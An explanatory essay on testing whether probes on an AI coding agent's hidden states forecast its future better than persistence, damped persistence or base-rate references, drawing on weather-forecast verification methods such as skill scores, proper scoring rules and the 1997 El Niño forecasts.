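# Testing whether an agent's hidden states predict its future better than a forecast of no change

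## The claim that an agent's hidden states predict its future

An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a language model, that works on a task over many steps. A coding agent, for instance, starts with a software repository and a bug report, then reads files, edits code and runs tests until it stops or hits a limit. Researchers call one attempt at a task, together with its step-by-step record, a run, or in many papers a "trajectory". Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, collected 22,714 runs from two models, and the median run had 52 steps.

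As the model generates text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, at every position. Researchers usually take the hidden state from the residual stream, a running vector that each layer uses as input and adds its output to. In the models Silva and colleagues used, the hidden state has 2,048 entries.

Nobody can tell what a hidden state's 2,048 numbers encode by looking at them, but researchers can test whether some property of the agent's situation is recoverable from them. A growing number of papers report that properties of the agent's future are recoverable too. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) lists several such results for reasoning models, including classifiers that decode a run's final answer well before it appears in the generated text. Because much of an agent's future looks just like its present, it is unclear what such results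 show.

### Training a probe, and pointing it at the future

Nearly all this work uses probes, small classifiers that take a hidden state as input and predict some property. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained their probes separately from the network under study so that the measurement could not alter the network. They compared the probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once.

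A linear probe has one weight for each entry of the hidden state. In the common logistic version it computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ the function 1/(1 + e^−x), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training means choosing w and b so that p comes out high on examples where the property held and low on examples where it did not. The language model itself stays as it was.

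A couple of thousand adjustable weights can fit a small dataset perfectly, noise included. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives the example of a probe with 8,192 inputs and only 100 training examples, which will fit those examples whether or not any signal exists. So researchers score probes on test data that they kept out of training. With agents, keeping out random moments is not enough, because two moments from one run, or two runs at the same bug, have nearly everything in common, and a probe could identify the bug and reproduce its usual outcome. The standard remedy is to put all runs of a task in either the training data or the test data. Silva and colleagues do this, as do *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) and *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), whose probe predicts from a model's current state whether the rest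 of the run will contain repeated derivations or explicit replanning.

To turn a probe into a forecaster, one changes only the labels, pairing the hidden state at step t with the property's value at step t + k, where k is the horizon. Silva and colleagues fitted a separate probe at each horizon from 0 to 50 steps and report scores above chance up to roughly 25 steps ahead.

Their score, like that of most papers in this area, is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve; some papers write AUC). *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting one half. Suppose a probe scores five moments. The tests later pass in three of them (the positives), which score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and fail in the other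 two (the negatives), which score 0.5 and 0.2. The positive has the higher score in five of the six possible positive-negative pairs, the exception being 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1 and coin-flipping gives 0.5 on average. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it.

### The forecast that nothing will change

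In an example run of 60 steps, the program fails its tests through step 29 and passes them from step 30 on. Whether it passes is a yes/no property, and the crudest way to forecast that property 10 steps ahead, from each of steps 1 to 50, is to predict its current value. The Glossary of Meteorology defines this rule for the weather under *persistence forecast*, and this report calls it persistence for agents too.

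At steps 1 to 19, the rule predicts "fail", and the program does fail ten steps later. At steps 30 to 50, it predicts "pass", which is also correct. It is wrong only at steps 20 to 29, when the program still fails but will pass ten steps later. The rule is therefore right in 40 of 50 forecasts, or 80%, without any foresight, but it is wrong in all 10 forecasts that span the change from failing to passing.

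Persistence also scores well on AUROC. Of the 50 target moments, 31 are passes and 19 are failures. Persistence predicts "pass" for 21 of the 31 passes and "fail" for everything else, so 21 passes rank above every failure and the other 10 tie with them. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (21 + 5)/31, or 0.84. It is 0.92 at a horizon of 5 steps and 0.68 at 20. Plotted, these numbers would form a smooth downward curve that could easily be mistaken for a planning ability with limited range.

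If an agent's hidden states perfectly encoded whether the tests pass now but contained nothing about later, a probe trained on labels from ten steps ahead would still be useful, because the present value is the best available guide to the future one. On this run, the probe could match the rule's 0.84. A forecaster with no information gets an AUROC of 0.5, so 0.5 is a very low bar for the internal state of a system that has just been reading the code and the test results.

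The example has one change in 60 steps, which is fairly close to real data. Silva and colleagues evaluate the program after each edit and carry the label forward until the next edit, so the label can change only at an edit, and the median run in their collection has two edits. A forecast of no change would be much less accurate for a property that flipped every few steps.

### Four claims inside one word

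Suppose that a probe on the hidden state at step 20 correctly predicts that the tests will pass at step 30. Saying that the agent "anticipates" its success could then mean at least four different claims, and each needs different evidence.

The most modest explanation is that the hidden state encodes the present state, which tends to last. This cannot fully explain the forecast at step 20 of the example, where the present value is the wrong answer, but it can account for most of the correct forecasts in an average over the run. Comparing the forecasts with persistence at the same moments tests this explanation. Persistence can carry forward either the true present state or a probe's reading of it (decoded persistence). Decoded persistence is closer to what a hidden state with no information about the future would yield.

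Another possibility is that the hidden state encodes stable facts about the task. If the activations at step 1 reflect a one-line fix in a familiar library, they can predict a pass at step 30 or step 50 without representing anything the agent will do. Comparison with a persistence forecast doesn't catch this, because the tests still fail at step 1 and persistence predicts that they will keep failing. Splitting the data by task doesn't catch it either, because a probe that has learned the signs of an easy bug in training can apply them to new bugs. Comparing runs of the same task by the same model helps, because the difficulty is constant and only the course of the run differs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* takes its title from the need to separate the two.

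The claim most readers probably have in mind is that the hidden state encodes a coming change. For example, the tests fail now, and the activations distinguish runs in which they will soon pass from runs in which they will keep failing. Evidence for this has to come from moments when the future could differ from the present, including those when it turned out not to. Otherwise, a probe that always predicted change would appear to do very well. The evidence also has to show that the forecast doesn't depend on the visible text alone, because if the agent has just written out its plan for the repair, anyone with the transcript can make the same forecast. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, therefore asks for controls against reconstruction of the target from the prompt, the observed choice and the representations of the candidate options. In Sion's own preregistered test of whether a language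 model's activations reveal the path it did not choose, a baseline with only the text and the observed choice did much better than the probe.

The strongest claim is that the agent uses the encoding to choose its actions. No probe score can establish this. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so its success shows a correlation between the representation and the property but not whether the property affects the model's output. The relevant evidence would come from an intervention, in which researchers alter the hidden state along the direction the probe found and check whether the agent's next edits change as the claim predicts. Silva and colleagues state that they have not done this and that their claims concern what the model represents.

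Sion draws slightly different distinctions, between future-directed content, the computation that constructs it, and its causal guidance of the choice. A hidden state could encode a coming change even if the agent has not simulated its next ten steps. It might instead reflect a stored regularity, such as the model's tendency to get the fix right after its second failed attempt. Sion also warns against inferring too much when a probe finds nothing. That result applies only to that probe on that population of examples, and the information may still be elsewhere in the model or in a form that a linear classifier cannot extract.

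These claims are compatible, and several may be true of the same run. However, even if only the two modest claims are true, the AUROC can still be respectable at long horizons.

### What shuffled labels can and cannot rule out

The usual control in this field is to shuffle the labels at random, retrain the probe and score it again. Silva and colleagues did this for each of their probes on the current state of the program, and the AUROC fell to 0.50. This rules out one explanation for the original scores, that the probes simply had enough capacity to fit any labels.

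Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised this worry about grammar in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Probes could label words as nouns, verbs and so on with high accuracy, but they might have learned the labelling themselves rather than found the grammar in the representation. The paper's control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever the word occurs, so a probe can do well only by memorising each word's label. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer was much better at memorising random labels.

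Selectivity is still a standard check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. That conclusion seems fair for a property of the present, but it does not follow for a property ten steps in the future.

The imaginary hidden states from earlier, which encode only the present value, show why. With the real labels from ten steps ahead, a probe on them reaches an AUROC of 0.84. Shuffling the labels breaks the link between hidden states and future labels, but it also breaks the link between present and future labels, so the score drops to about 0.5. Hidden states that do encode the coming change would also score high with real labels and about 0.5 with shuffled ones. The control was not designed to distinguish these two cases and cannot do so.

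Some papers shuffle labels in more restricted ways. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps whole sequences of labels between examples, which preserves how labels follow one another in time. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning, to test whether a probe has learned more than how far along the chain a state is. The probe had learned more, since its AUROC exceeded the control's by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. Neither shuffle keeps the present value fixed. A control for persistence would have to shuffle future labels only among moments with the same present value. The control probe could then still use the present value, and the real probe would show foresight only to the extent that it outscored the control.

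Weather forecasters met this problem in the nineteenth century because they issued thousands of forecasts about conditions that often stay the same, and the outcomes were recorded within a day or two. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts how J. P. Finley reported tornado forecasts in 1884 that were right 96.6% of the time. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert replied that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Meteorologists still use random chance as one of several baselines, but *Forecast verification*, a guide by people in the field, warns that it is usually not the best one and that persistence or the long-term average may be better.

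## Skill scores measure accuracy against a reference forecast

Meteorologists now usually express a comparison like Gilbert's as one number, the skill score:

skill = (score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score)

The numerator is the forecast's improvement over the reference, and the denominator is the improvement a perfect forecast would make. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that the ratio is 1 for an optimal forecast, 0 for the reference and negative for a forecast worse than the reference. With "no tornado" as the reference, Finley's skill was (96.6 − 98.2)/(100 − 98.2), or −0.89.

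The formula works with any score that has a known, finite perfect value. For a numerical target, such as the number of failing tests, the score is usually the mean squared error, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. The Brier score is the same calculation for a yes/no target, with a probability as the forecast and 1 or 0 as the outcome. Log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Accuracy is the share of correct forecasts.

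| Score | Perfect value | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (MSE) | 0 | 1 − MSE / MSE of reference |
| Brier score | 0 | 1 − Brier / Brier of reference |
| Log loss | 0 | 1 − log loss / log loss of reference |
| Accuracy | 1 | (accuracy − accuracy of reference) / (1 − accuracy of reference) |

In the 60-step run described earlier, persistence was right in 80% of its forecasts at a horizon of 10 steps. A probe that was right in 85% would have a skill of 0.05/0.20, or 0.25, because it would make a quarter fewer errors than persistence.

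When the reference is random guessing that predicts "pass" as often as the forecast does, accuracy skill is called the Heidke skill score, or Cohen's kappa in statistics. EUMeTrain's *Heidke Skill Score (HSS)*, a training page for weather forecasters, suggests that the score is popular partly because random guessing is relatively easy to beat. Persistence, for example, scores 0.61 on the 60-step run.

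### Proper scoring rules

A logistic probe outputs a probability, but accuracy discards most of that information by counting both 0.51 and 0.99 as "pass". The lost information matters at long horizons, where even an excellent forecaster would be unsure. If the agent repairs its program in three out of ten situations with indistinguishable hidden states, the right forecast is 0.3, and a probe that outputs 0.3 should get the best average score.

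A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can never expect a better score by stating a probability other than the one they believe. It is strictly proper if every other probability has a worse expected score. For the Brier score, the proof takes one line. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the squared difference is zero only when p equals q. Log loss is strictly proper too.

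Mean absolute error is not a proper score. When the true probability is 0.3, a forecast of 0.3 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of 0 has an expected error of 0.30. Choosing between probes by absolute error would therefore favour those that round their probabilities to 0 or 1. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because with a true probability of 0.3, any forecast below 0.5 does equally well.

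Statisticians and meteorologists developed the theory of proper scoring rules for forecasts of all kinds. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces its growth in the 1970s through meteorology, economics and psychology. The theory suits probes particularly well because researchers normally train a logistic probe by minimising log loss, which pushes its outputs towards the true probabilities. A strictly proper score on test data then measures how close those outputs are.

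The choice between the Brier score and log loss is less clear. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends always including the logarithmic score, because it translates directly into probabilities and bits of information. With logarithms to base 2, a forecaster who always answers 0.5 has a log loss of exactly one bit. But persistence forecasts only 1 or 0, so its log loss becomes infinite as soon as it is wrong once, and any probe that avoids complete certainty would appear to have a skill of 1. To use log loss, one must first soften persistence into probabilities such as 0.9 and 0.1. The Brier score can use persistence unchanged, because the largest possible error on a single forecast is 1.

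### The same probe against two references

Suppose the tests pass at half of the target moments in a test set. The base-rate forecast is then always 0.5, and its Brier score is 0.25. Persistence has a squared error of 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, so its Brier score is its error rate. If the program's status at the target moment differs from its present status in 10% of cases, persistence has a Brier score of 0.10. The probe scores 0.095.

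Against the base rate, the probe's skill is 1 − 0.095/0.25 = 0.62. Against persistence, it is 1 − 0.095/0.10 = 0.05.

Both numbers are correct, but they support very different claims. The probe removes 62% of the base-rate forecast's error, and persistence alone removes 60%. A reader who saw only the 0.62 would not know that assuming the tests' current pass or fail status will persist does almost as well.

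Real forecasts show the same effect in a milder form. In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert evaluated 27 years of forecasts of Europe's average summer temperature with a score that extends mean absolute error to whole probability distributions. The forecasts had an average error of 0.138 degrees, compared with 0.215 for the long-term climate record used as a forecast and 0.179 for a forecast calculated from the previous summer's temperature. Their skill was therefore 0.36 against the climate record but 0.23 against the forecast based on the previous summer. Temperatures had a clear trend over the period, so the previous summer was a better guide than the average of all summers. Siegert advises using such patterns in the reference forecast to avoid overestimating what the evaluated forecast adds.

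Even 0.05 may overstate the probe's skill, because a weighted combination of persistence and the base rate is a more accurate reference forecast than either alone. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* describes this result as long known and largely ignored.

### Correlation and two kinds of bias

A skill score doesn't indicate why a probe did well or badly. Allan Murphy, who later wrote the history of the Finley affair, showed in 1988 how to split mean-squared-error skill into three parts. When the reference is the average outcome in the test data,

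skill = r² − (r − s_f/s_x)² − ((m_f − m_x)/s_x)²

Here r is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, s_f and s_x are their standard deviations, and m_f and m_x are their means. The formula also applies to the Brier score, which is a mean squared error. In climpred, a software package for checking climate predictions, the two subtracted terms are called the conditional and unconditional bias.

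The squared correlation is the skill the probe would have after the best possible straight-line adjustment to its outputs, so it is the part of the skill score that bears most directly on what the hidden state contains.

The conditional bias is zero when the standard deviation of the forecasts equals that of the outcomes multiplied by the correlation between the two. A probe with 2,048 weights and too little training data is likely to make forecasts that vary more than this. The forecasts may also vary too little if the training procedure penalised large weights too heavily.

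The unconditional bias grows as the average forecast gets further from the base rate. A probe would have this bias if researchers trained it on equal numbers of passes and failures and then tested it on an agent that usually fails.

The Brier example shows why the split is useful. Suppose the probe's forecasts have a mean of 0.55, a standard deviation of 0.45 and a correlation of 0.8 with the outcomes. Half the outcomes are passes, so they have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If changes from pass to fail are as common as the reverse, persistence also has a correlation of 0.8 with the outcomes.

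| Forecast | Squared correlation | Conditional bias | Unconditional bias | Skill against base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| Persistence | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

On these numbers, the probe's forecasts track the future no more closely than persistence does. The probe comes out ahead only because its forecasts are less extreme. Another probe could have the same Brier score of 0.095 with a squared correlation of 0.70 and biases that add up to 0.08. That probe would be much more interesting, since a simple recalibration would bring out information that persistence lacks. (Equal correlations don't quite settle the matter for the first probe, as it may err at different moments from persistence, in which case a combination of the two would beat both.)

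Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, used this kind of decomposition to examine the anomaly correlation, a common measure for weather models. The anomaly correlation is the correlation between forecast and observed departures from the long-term average. *Forecast verification* cautions that a good value does not guarantee accurate forecasts, because the measure is insensitive to bias. Murphy (1996), in *General Decompositions of MSE-Based Skill Scores*, worked out corresponding formulas for skill against persistence rather than the base rate.

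### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it does not measure calibration, the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. In the Brier example, persistence has an AUROC of 0.90 and a Brier score of 0.10. Changing its forecasts of 1 to 0.5 would leave the AUROC unchanged but raise the Brier score to 0.175.

This is a fairly minor fault when the question is what a hidden state contains. Recalibration can correct bad probabilities without any new information from the model, so *Forecast verification* describes the measure as one of potential usefulness. Calibration matters when someone wants to act on the probabilities, for example by stopping any run whose predicted chance of success falls below 10%.

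The choice of zero point is a more serious problem. "Above chance" means only that the probe is better than a constant forecast, which gives every case the same score. Setting the reference to 0.5 in the skill formula gives 2 × AUROC − 1, which has the form of a skill score but still compares the probe with a constant forecast.

For a yes/no forecast such as persistence, there is a way to get the AUROC without counting pairs. An older standard of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)*, gives a rescaled score that is comparable to the area under the curve:

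AUROC = (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate) / 2

The hit rate is the share of actual passes that the forecast predicted, and the false-alarm rate is the share of actual failures that it predicted would pass. In the Brier example, these rates are 0.9 and 0.1, which gives the 0.90.

Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.92 on the same moments. Its skill is 0.84 against a reference of 0.5, and (0.92 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90), or 0.20, against persistence.

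Persistence ranks 81% of the positive-negative pairs of moments correctly and 1% wrongly, and it ties on the remaining 18%. In a tied pair, the tests have the same status at both moments, but that status is about to change in only one of them. A probe that kept all of persistence's rankings and ordered the tied pairs at random would also have an AUROC of 0.90. To reach 0.92, it would have to order about 61% of the tied pairs correctly. Only the tied pairs, less than a fifth of the total, test foresight, so a probe can have a high AUROC and still do poorly on them.

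### Where skill scores mislead

Most of a skill score's problems come from its denominator. At very short horizons, persistence is nearly perfect, so the denominator, which measures the room for improvement over persistence, is close to zero. If persistence gets 5 of 500 forecasts wrong, its Brier score is 0.010, and a probe that scores 0.012 has a skill of −0.20. If persistence had made three more errors and the probe's score had stayed the same, the skill would have been +0.25. *Forecast verification* warns of this instability in small datasets and adds that rarer events need larger samples.

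Small samples also bias skill scores. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, considers two forecasting systems with equally large random errors, so neither has true skill over the other. With N forecasts, the expected skill score is 1 − N/(N − 2), which is −0.25 for 10 forecasts and about −0.02 for 100. The bias is negative whichever system is the reference, so on average each looks worse than the other. Wheatcroft prefers the plain difference between the two scores, which does not have this bias. In the Brier example, the difference is 0.005.

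Gneiting and Raftery also note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, so forecasters can sometimes score better by reporting probabilities that differ from their actual beliefs. For the Brier skill score, this advantage becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Researchers train probes on log loss rather than on skill, so the flaw probably matters only when they use skill on a small sample to choose among many layers or probes.

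Sources disagree on whether skill scores can be compared across datasets. EUMeTrain's page on the Heidke score treats such comparisons as safe because the formula divides by the total range of possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery present skill scores as a way to address differences in how predictable situations are, but regard scores as directly comparable only on exactly the same set of situations. Their more cautious view is better for agents, because a skill of 0.62 against the base rate on one benchmark and 0.05 against persistence on another may come from equally good probes. Even when both benchmarks use persistence as the reference, it is much harder to beat where programs rarely change. Hamill and Juras (2006) also warn in *Measuring forecast skill* that the Brier skill score can be misleading if the base rate varies among the tasks in a pooled sample.

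The other end of the scale is also uncertain. Wheatcroft objects that a perfect score is often out of reach for any forecaster, because imperfect observations leave more than one outcome possible. An agent's future is similarly uncertain, because language models usually pick each piece of text partly at random. If the best possible forecast in the Brier example had a score of 0.08, the probe would have achieved a quarter of the possible improvement over persistence, although its skill score is only 0.05. A low skill score is therefore weak evidence that the hidden state lacks information about the future. Weather forecasters can't find out the best possible score, but researchers who study agents could estimate it by restarting an agent many times from the same step and recording how often the tests pass, though this would take a lot of computation.

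Setting negative skill scores to zero before plotting or averaging them can distort the results. People may be tempted to do this because negative skill has no lower limit. If a probe's sk
scores on five tasks are 0.15, 0.10, 0, −0.10 and −0.15, their average is zero, which is what one would expect from a useless probe and some noise. Clipping the negative scores raises the average to 0.05. It also hides the difference between a probe that matches persistence and one that is far worse, perhaps because it cannot even decode the present state.

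Averaging unclipped skills can also give too much weight to a task on which persistence leaves little room for improvement. If persistence has a Brier score of 0.20 on one task and 0.01 on another, and a probe has 0.16 and 0.03, the two skills are 0.20 and −2. Their average is −0.90, mostly because of the second task. Adding the errors across tasks before taking the ratio gives 1 − 0.19/0.21, or about 0.10. The older WMO standard likewise sums the errors of forecast and reference over all locations before taking the ratio. Reporting the raw scores of the probe and each reference would avoid most of these difficulties, since readers could calculate whichever comparison they need.

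### What the World Meteorological Organization requires

The WMO sets common rules so that forecasting centres around the world can compare their results. Its manual for these centres (WMO, 2023) requires seasonal probability forecasts to be assessed with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) and a reliability diagram. The diagram plots observed frequencies against forecast probabilities to show calibration, which AUROC does not measure. Seasonal forecasts of a single value need a mean-squared-error skill score, and global maps must also show the score's three-term decomposition.

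Centres must also check the forecast and the reference against the same record of what happened. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores* includes this shared test data in its definition of a skill score. For medium-range forecasts, centres must use a common climate record, so that none can look better by choosing an easier reference. Error bars on seasonal scores are strongly recommended but not mandatory. Equivalent rules on shared data and references for probes would require every paper on a given benchmark to score the same reference forecasts on the same moments.

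The standards' choice of reference would serve research on agents badly. The WMO's seasonal skill scores use the long-term climate as their reference, and the older standard never recommends ordinary persistence for scores of this type, because it is too easy to beat. The decomposition shows why. A persistence forecast varies about as much as the outcomes do and has little overall bias, so its skill against the base rate is roughly 2r − 1, where r is the correlation between present and future. That skill is positive only if r exceeds 0.5, and many seasonal averages fall short of that. In the Brier example r is 0.8, so persistence is much harder to beat, and using it as the reference reduces the probe's skill from 0.62 to 0.05.

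## Which reference to beat

The probe in the Brier example loses its remaining skill of 0.05 when the reference is damped persistence, a weighted combination of persistence and the base rate. Damped persistence needs no more data than those two references, and a short calculation gives the error of all three.

### Three errors from one correlation

Suppose the target is stationary, meaning that its mean m, its variance v and the correlation r between its present value x and its future value y do not change over time.

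The base-rate forecast is always m. Its mean squared error is the average of (y − m)², which is the variance v.

Persistence forecasts x, so its error is the average of (y − x)². Writing the difference as (y − m) − (x − m) and expanding the square gives

v + v − 2rv = 2v(1 − r)

Damped persistence starts at the mean and goes a fraction a of the way to the present value, so its forecast is m + a(x − m). The same expansion gives an error of

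v(1 − 2ar + a²) = v(1 − r²) + v(a − r)²

The last term is zero when a equals r, so the best fraction is the correlation, and the remaining error is v(1 − r²). *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* (Voyant, Notton and colleagues, 2022) derives the same forecast for sunlight, with weight r on the latest observation and 1 − r on the historical mean.

Setting a = 0 gives the base rate and a = 1 gives persistence, so the best combination is never worse than either. Persistence beats the base rate only if 2(1 − r) is less than 1, so r must exceed 0.5. If the present is uncorrelated with the future, persistence has twice the mean squared error of the base rate, because the present's random deviation adds to the future's. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) describes the same ceiling as a root-mean-square error √2 times that of the base rate.

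The same algebra applies to yes/no targets scored with the Brier score, where the variance is q(1 − q) for a base rate q. In the running example, v is 0.25 and r is 0.8, so damped persistence forecasts 0.9 if the tests pass now and 0.1 if they fail. Because the result changes in 10% of cases, the tests pass at the target moment with exactly these frequencies, so no forecast based on the present value alone can do better.

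| Reference | Error | Brier score | Skill of a probe that scores 0.095 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | v | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| Persistence | 2v(1 − r) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Damped persistence | v(1 − r²) | 0.09 | −0.06 |

The probe beats persistence, which forecasts that no test will change status, but loses to damped persistence, which hedges that forecast according to how often the tests change status. The probe hedges too, but anyone who knows how often the tests change can do the same without reading the agent's hidden states.

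Dividing the third error by the second gives (1 + r)/2, so damped persistence has a skill of (1 − r)/2 against ordinary persistence. A probe is interesting only if its skill against persistence exceeds that number, which is 0.10 in the example and shrinks as r approaches 1. *Too Rare to Learn* (2026), a study of a machine-learning model of the Bay of Bengal, checks this for forecasts one day ahead. The fitted fraction was 0.97, and damped persistence had a skill of only 0.010 against persistence, while the base rate had nearly four times persistence's error. The model's ocean-only version had a skill of 0.048 to 0.161 against persistence, so it also beat damped persistence.

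Persistence has an AUROC of 0.90 with or without damping, so a paper that reports only AUROC can use plain persistence as long as the reference uses only the present value.

### Murphy's complaint

Allan Murphy argued for the combination in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* (1992). He wrote that forecasters generally agreed that a skill score should use the most accurate naive method as its reference, but that results on which method that is, by then more than 30 years old, had little if any effect on practice. Murphy expected the skill scores of many operational forecasts to fall if forecasters adopted the combination, which may be partly why they hadn't.

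Solar forecasters have since adopted the idea. *Standard of reference* (2019) recommends the combination for day-ahead forecasts, to avoid exaggerated skill scores, and *Verification of deterministic solar forecasts* recommends it for comparisons across models, places and periods. According to *Making reference solar forecasts with climatology, persistence, and their optimal convex combination* (2019), the correlation at the forecast horizon is the main guide to choosing a reference. This fits the derivation above and means the right choice can differ between 5 steps and 50. Some work on AI weather models also includes the combination. For example, *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) fits a damped persistence forecast that starts from the average of the past seven days.

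### The El Niño forecasts of 1997

Climate forecasters learned in the 1990s how much a better reference can change a forecast's apparent skill. El Niño is a warming of the equatorial Pacific that recurs every few years and disrupts weather worldwide; La Niña is its cold counterpart. Forecasters track both by how far sea-surface temperatures depart from normal in a few regions of the ocean, such as Niño 3 and Niño 3.4.

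The usual test of an El Niño model was whether it beat persistence, the forecast of no change. In a 1994 comparison, five models forecasting two seasons ahead explained about 40% of the variance in tropical Pacific sea surface temperatures, against about 5% for persistence. Knaff and Landsea (1997), in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*, argued that this test was too easy. In January 1988, the sea surface temperature in the Niño 3 region was 0.75 degrees above normal, down from 2.03 degrees the previous September. Persistence forecast that it would stay at 0.75, but a strong La Niña followed within months. Any model that predicted even a return to normal would have beaten persistence, although the fall was already visible in the data.

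Knaff and Landsea's replacement, ENSO-CLIPER, is a set of regressions with no physics in it. They selected the predictors for each regression from 14 candidates: averages of the forecast index over the past one, three or five months, its trends over similar periods, and the recent level and trend of four related indices. They kept a predictor only if it was statistically significant and explained at least another 2.5% of the variance. If no predictor qualified, the forecast was the long-term average. They fitted a separate equation for each starting month because El Niño conditions persist much better at some times of year than at others. Hurricane forecasters had used a benchmark of this kind since the 1970s.

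At a lead of 6 to 8 months, ENSO-CLIPER explained 34% of the variance in Niño 3.4, averaged over the year and adjusted for the usual loss of accuracy on new data, while persistence explained 7%. A regression on past values could therefore achieve most of the improvement over persistence that the 1994 comparison had counted as skill, though the periods differ and the figures are not strictly comparable.

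Forecasting groups then predicted the El Niño of 1997–98 in real time. Landsea and Knaff (2000) compared 12 models with ENSO-CLIPER in *How Much Skill Was There in Forecasting the Very Strong 1997–98 El Niño?* The table gives root-mean-square errors in degrees for Niño 3.4 over the whole event. The first model is the physical ocean-atmosphere model of the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP), and the second is a statistical method.

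| Forecast | 0–2 months ahead | 3–5 months | 6–8 months | 9–11 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1.19 | 1.96 | 2.06 | 2.12 |
| ENSO-CLIPER | 0.40 | 0.77 | 1.06 | 1.38 |
| NCEP model | 0.48 | 0.82 | 1.11 | not issued |
| Canonical correlation analysis | 0.63 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.13 |

At leads of 6 to 8 months, the NCEP model's error was 46% smaller than that of persistence but 5% larger than that of ENSO-CLIPER. None of the 12 models beat ENSO-CLIPER over the whole event at any lead up to 8 months, though a few did at longer leads.

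*Science* had meanwhile reported "Models win big in forecasting El Niño", based on an early analysis that covered only the onset. At the 6-to-8-month lead, the NCEP model's error for the onset was 31% lower than ENSO-CLIPER's. But for the decay, its error at the same lead was 1.43 degrees, compared with 0.41 for ENSO-CLIPER.

Landsea and Knaff had only seven forecasts at each lead, all from one event, and they acknowledge that this is too few for meaningful significance tests. So we can't conclude from the near-ties in the table that ENSO-CLIPER was the better forecast. The gap between persistence and all the other forecasts is much larger, which is why they looked so good when compared with persistence.

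Landsea and Knaff also separate skill from usefulness. They call a forecast useful if its typical error for Niño 3.4 is below about one degree, roughly the width of each of their categories, which range from strong La Niña to strong El Niño. By that standard, several models without skill gave useful forecasts a few months ahead, and so did ENSO-CLIPER. A probe that only matches persistence may likewise be worth having if it spares someone a long test run, regardless of whether it is evidence of foresight.

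### The same references for an agent

The simplest reference for an agent predicts that the last observed label, such as the result of the latest test run, will not change. Its damped form needs one correlation for each horizon, which researchers can estimate from the training runs.

The base rate can depend on the step number. Programs usually start out broken, so "pass" is a much better guess at step 50 than at step 5, and a single average over all steps ignores this difference. Weather averages similarly depend on the season. *WeatherBench* (2020), a benchmark for machine-learning weather models, reports forecast errors for a standard measure of the pressure pattern in the middle of the atmosphere. Forecasting the overall average gives an error of 1,075, while forecasting the average for that week of the year gives 816. Persistence three days ahead has an error of 936, so it beats the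 overall average but not the weekly one. *WeatherBench* concludes that a useful forecast has to beat both persistence and the weekly average.

Some work on agents already uses how long the agent has been running as a baseline. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* compares its probes with a classifier whose only inputs are the number of tokens so far, its logarithm and the number of turns. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) studies how quickly an exchange about the plan loses its influence on an agent's hidden states in simulated household tasks. On unseen tasks, a forecast from the step number alone explained 57.5% of the variance in that influence, and a probe on the hidden states explained 84.7%. The probe clearly does better, but the 84.7% alone would overstate how much the hidden states add to the step number.

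The clock must not include information from the future. For example, "halfway through the run" is not a valid input, because nobody knows how long a run will be until it ends.

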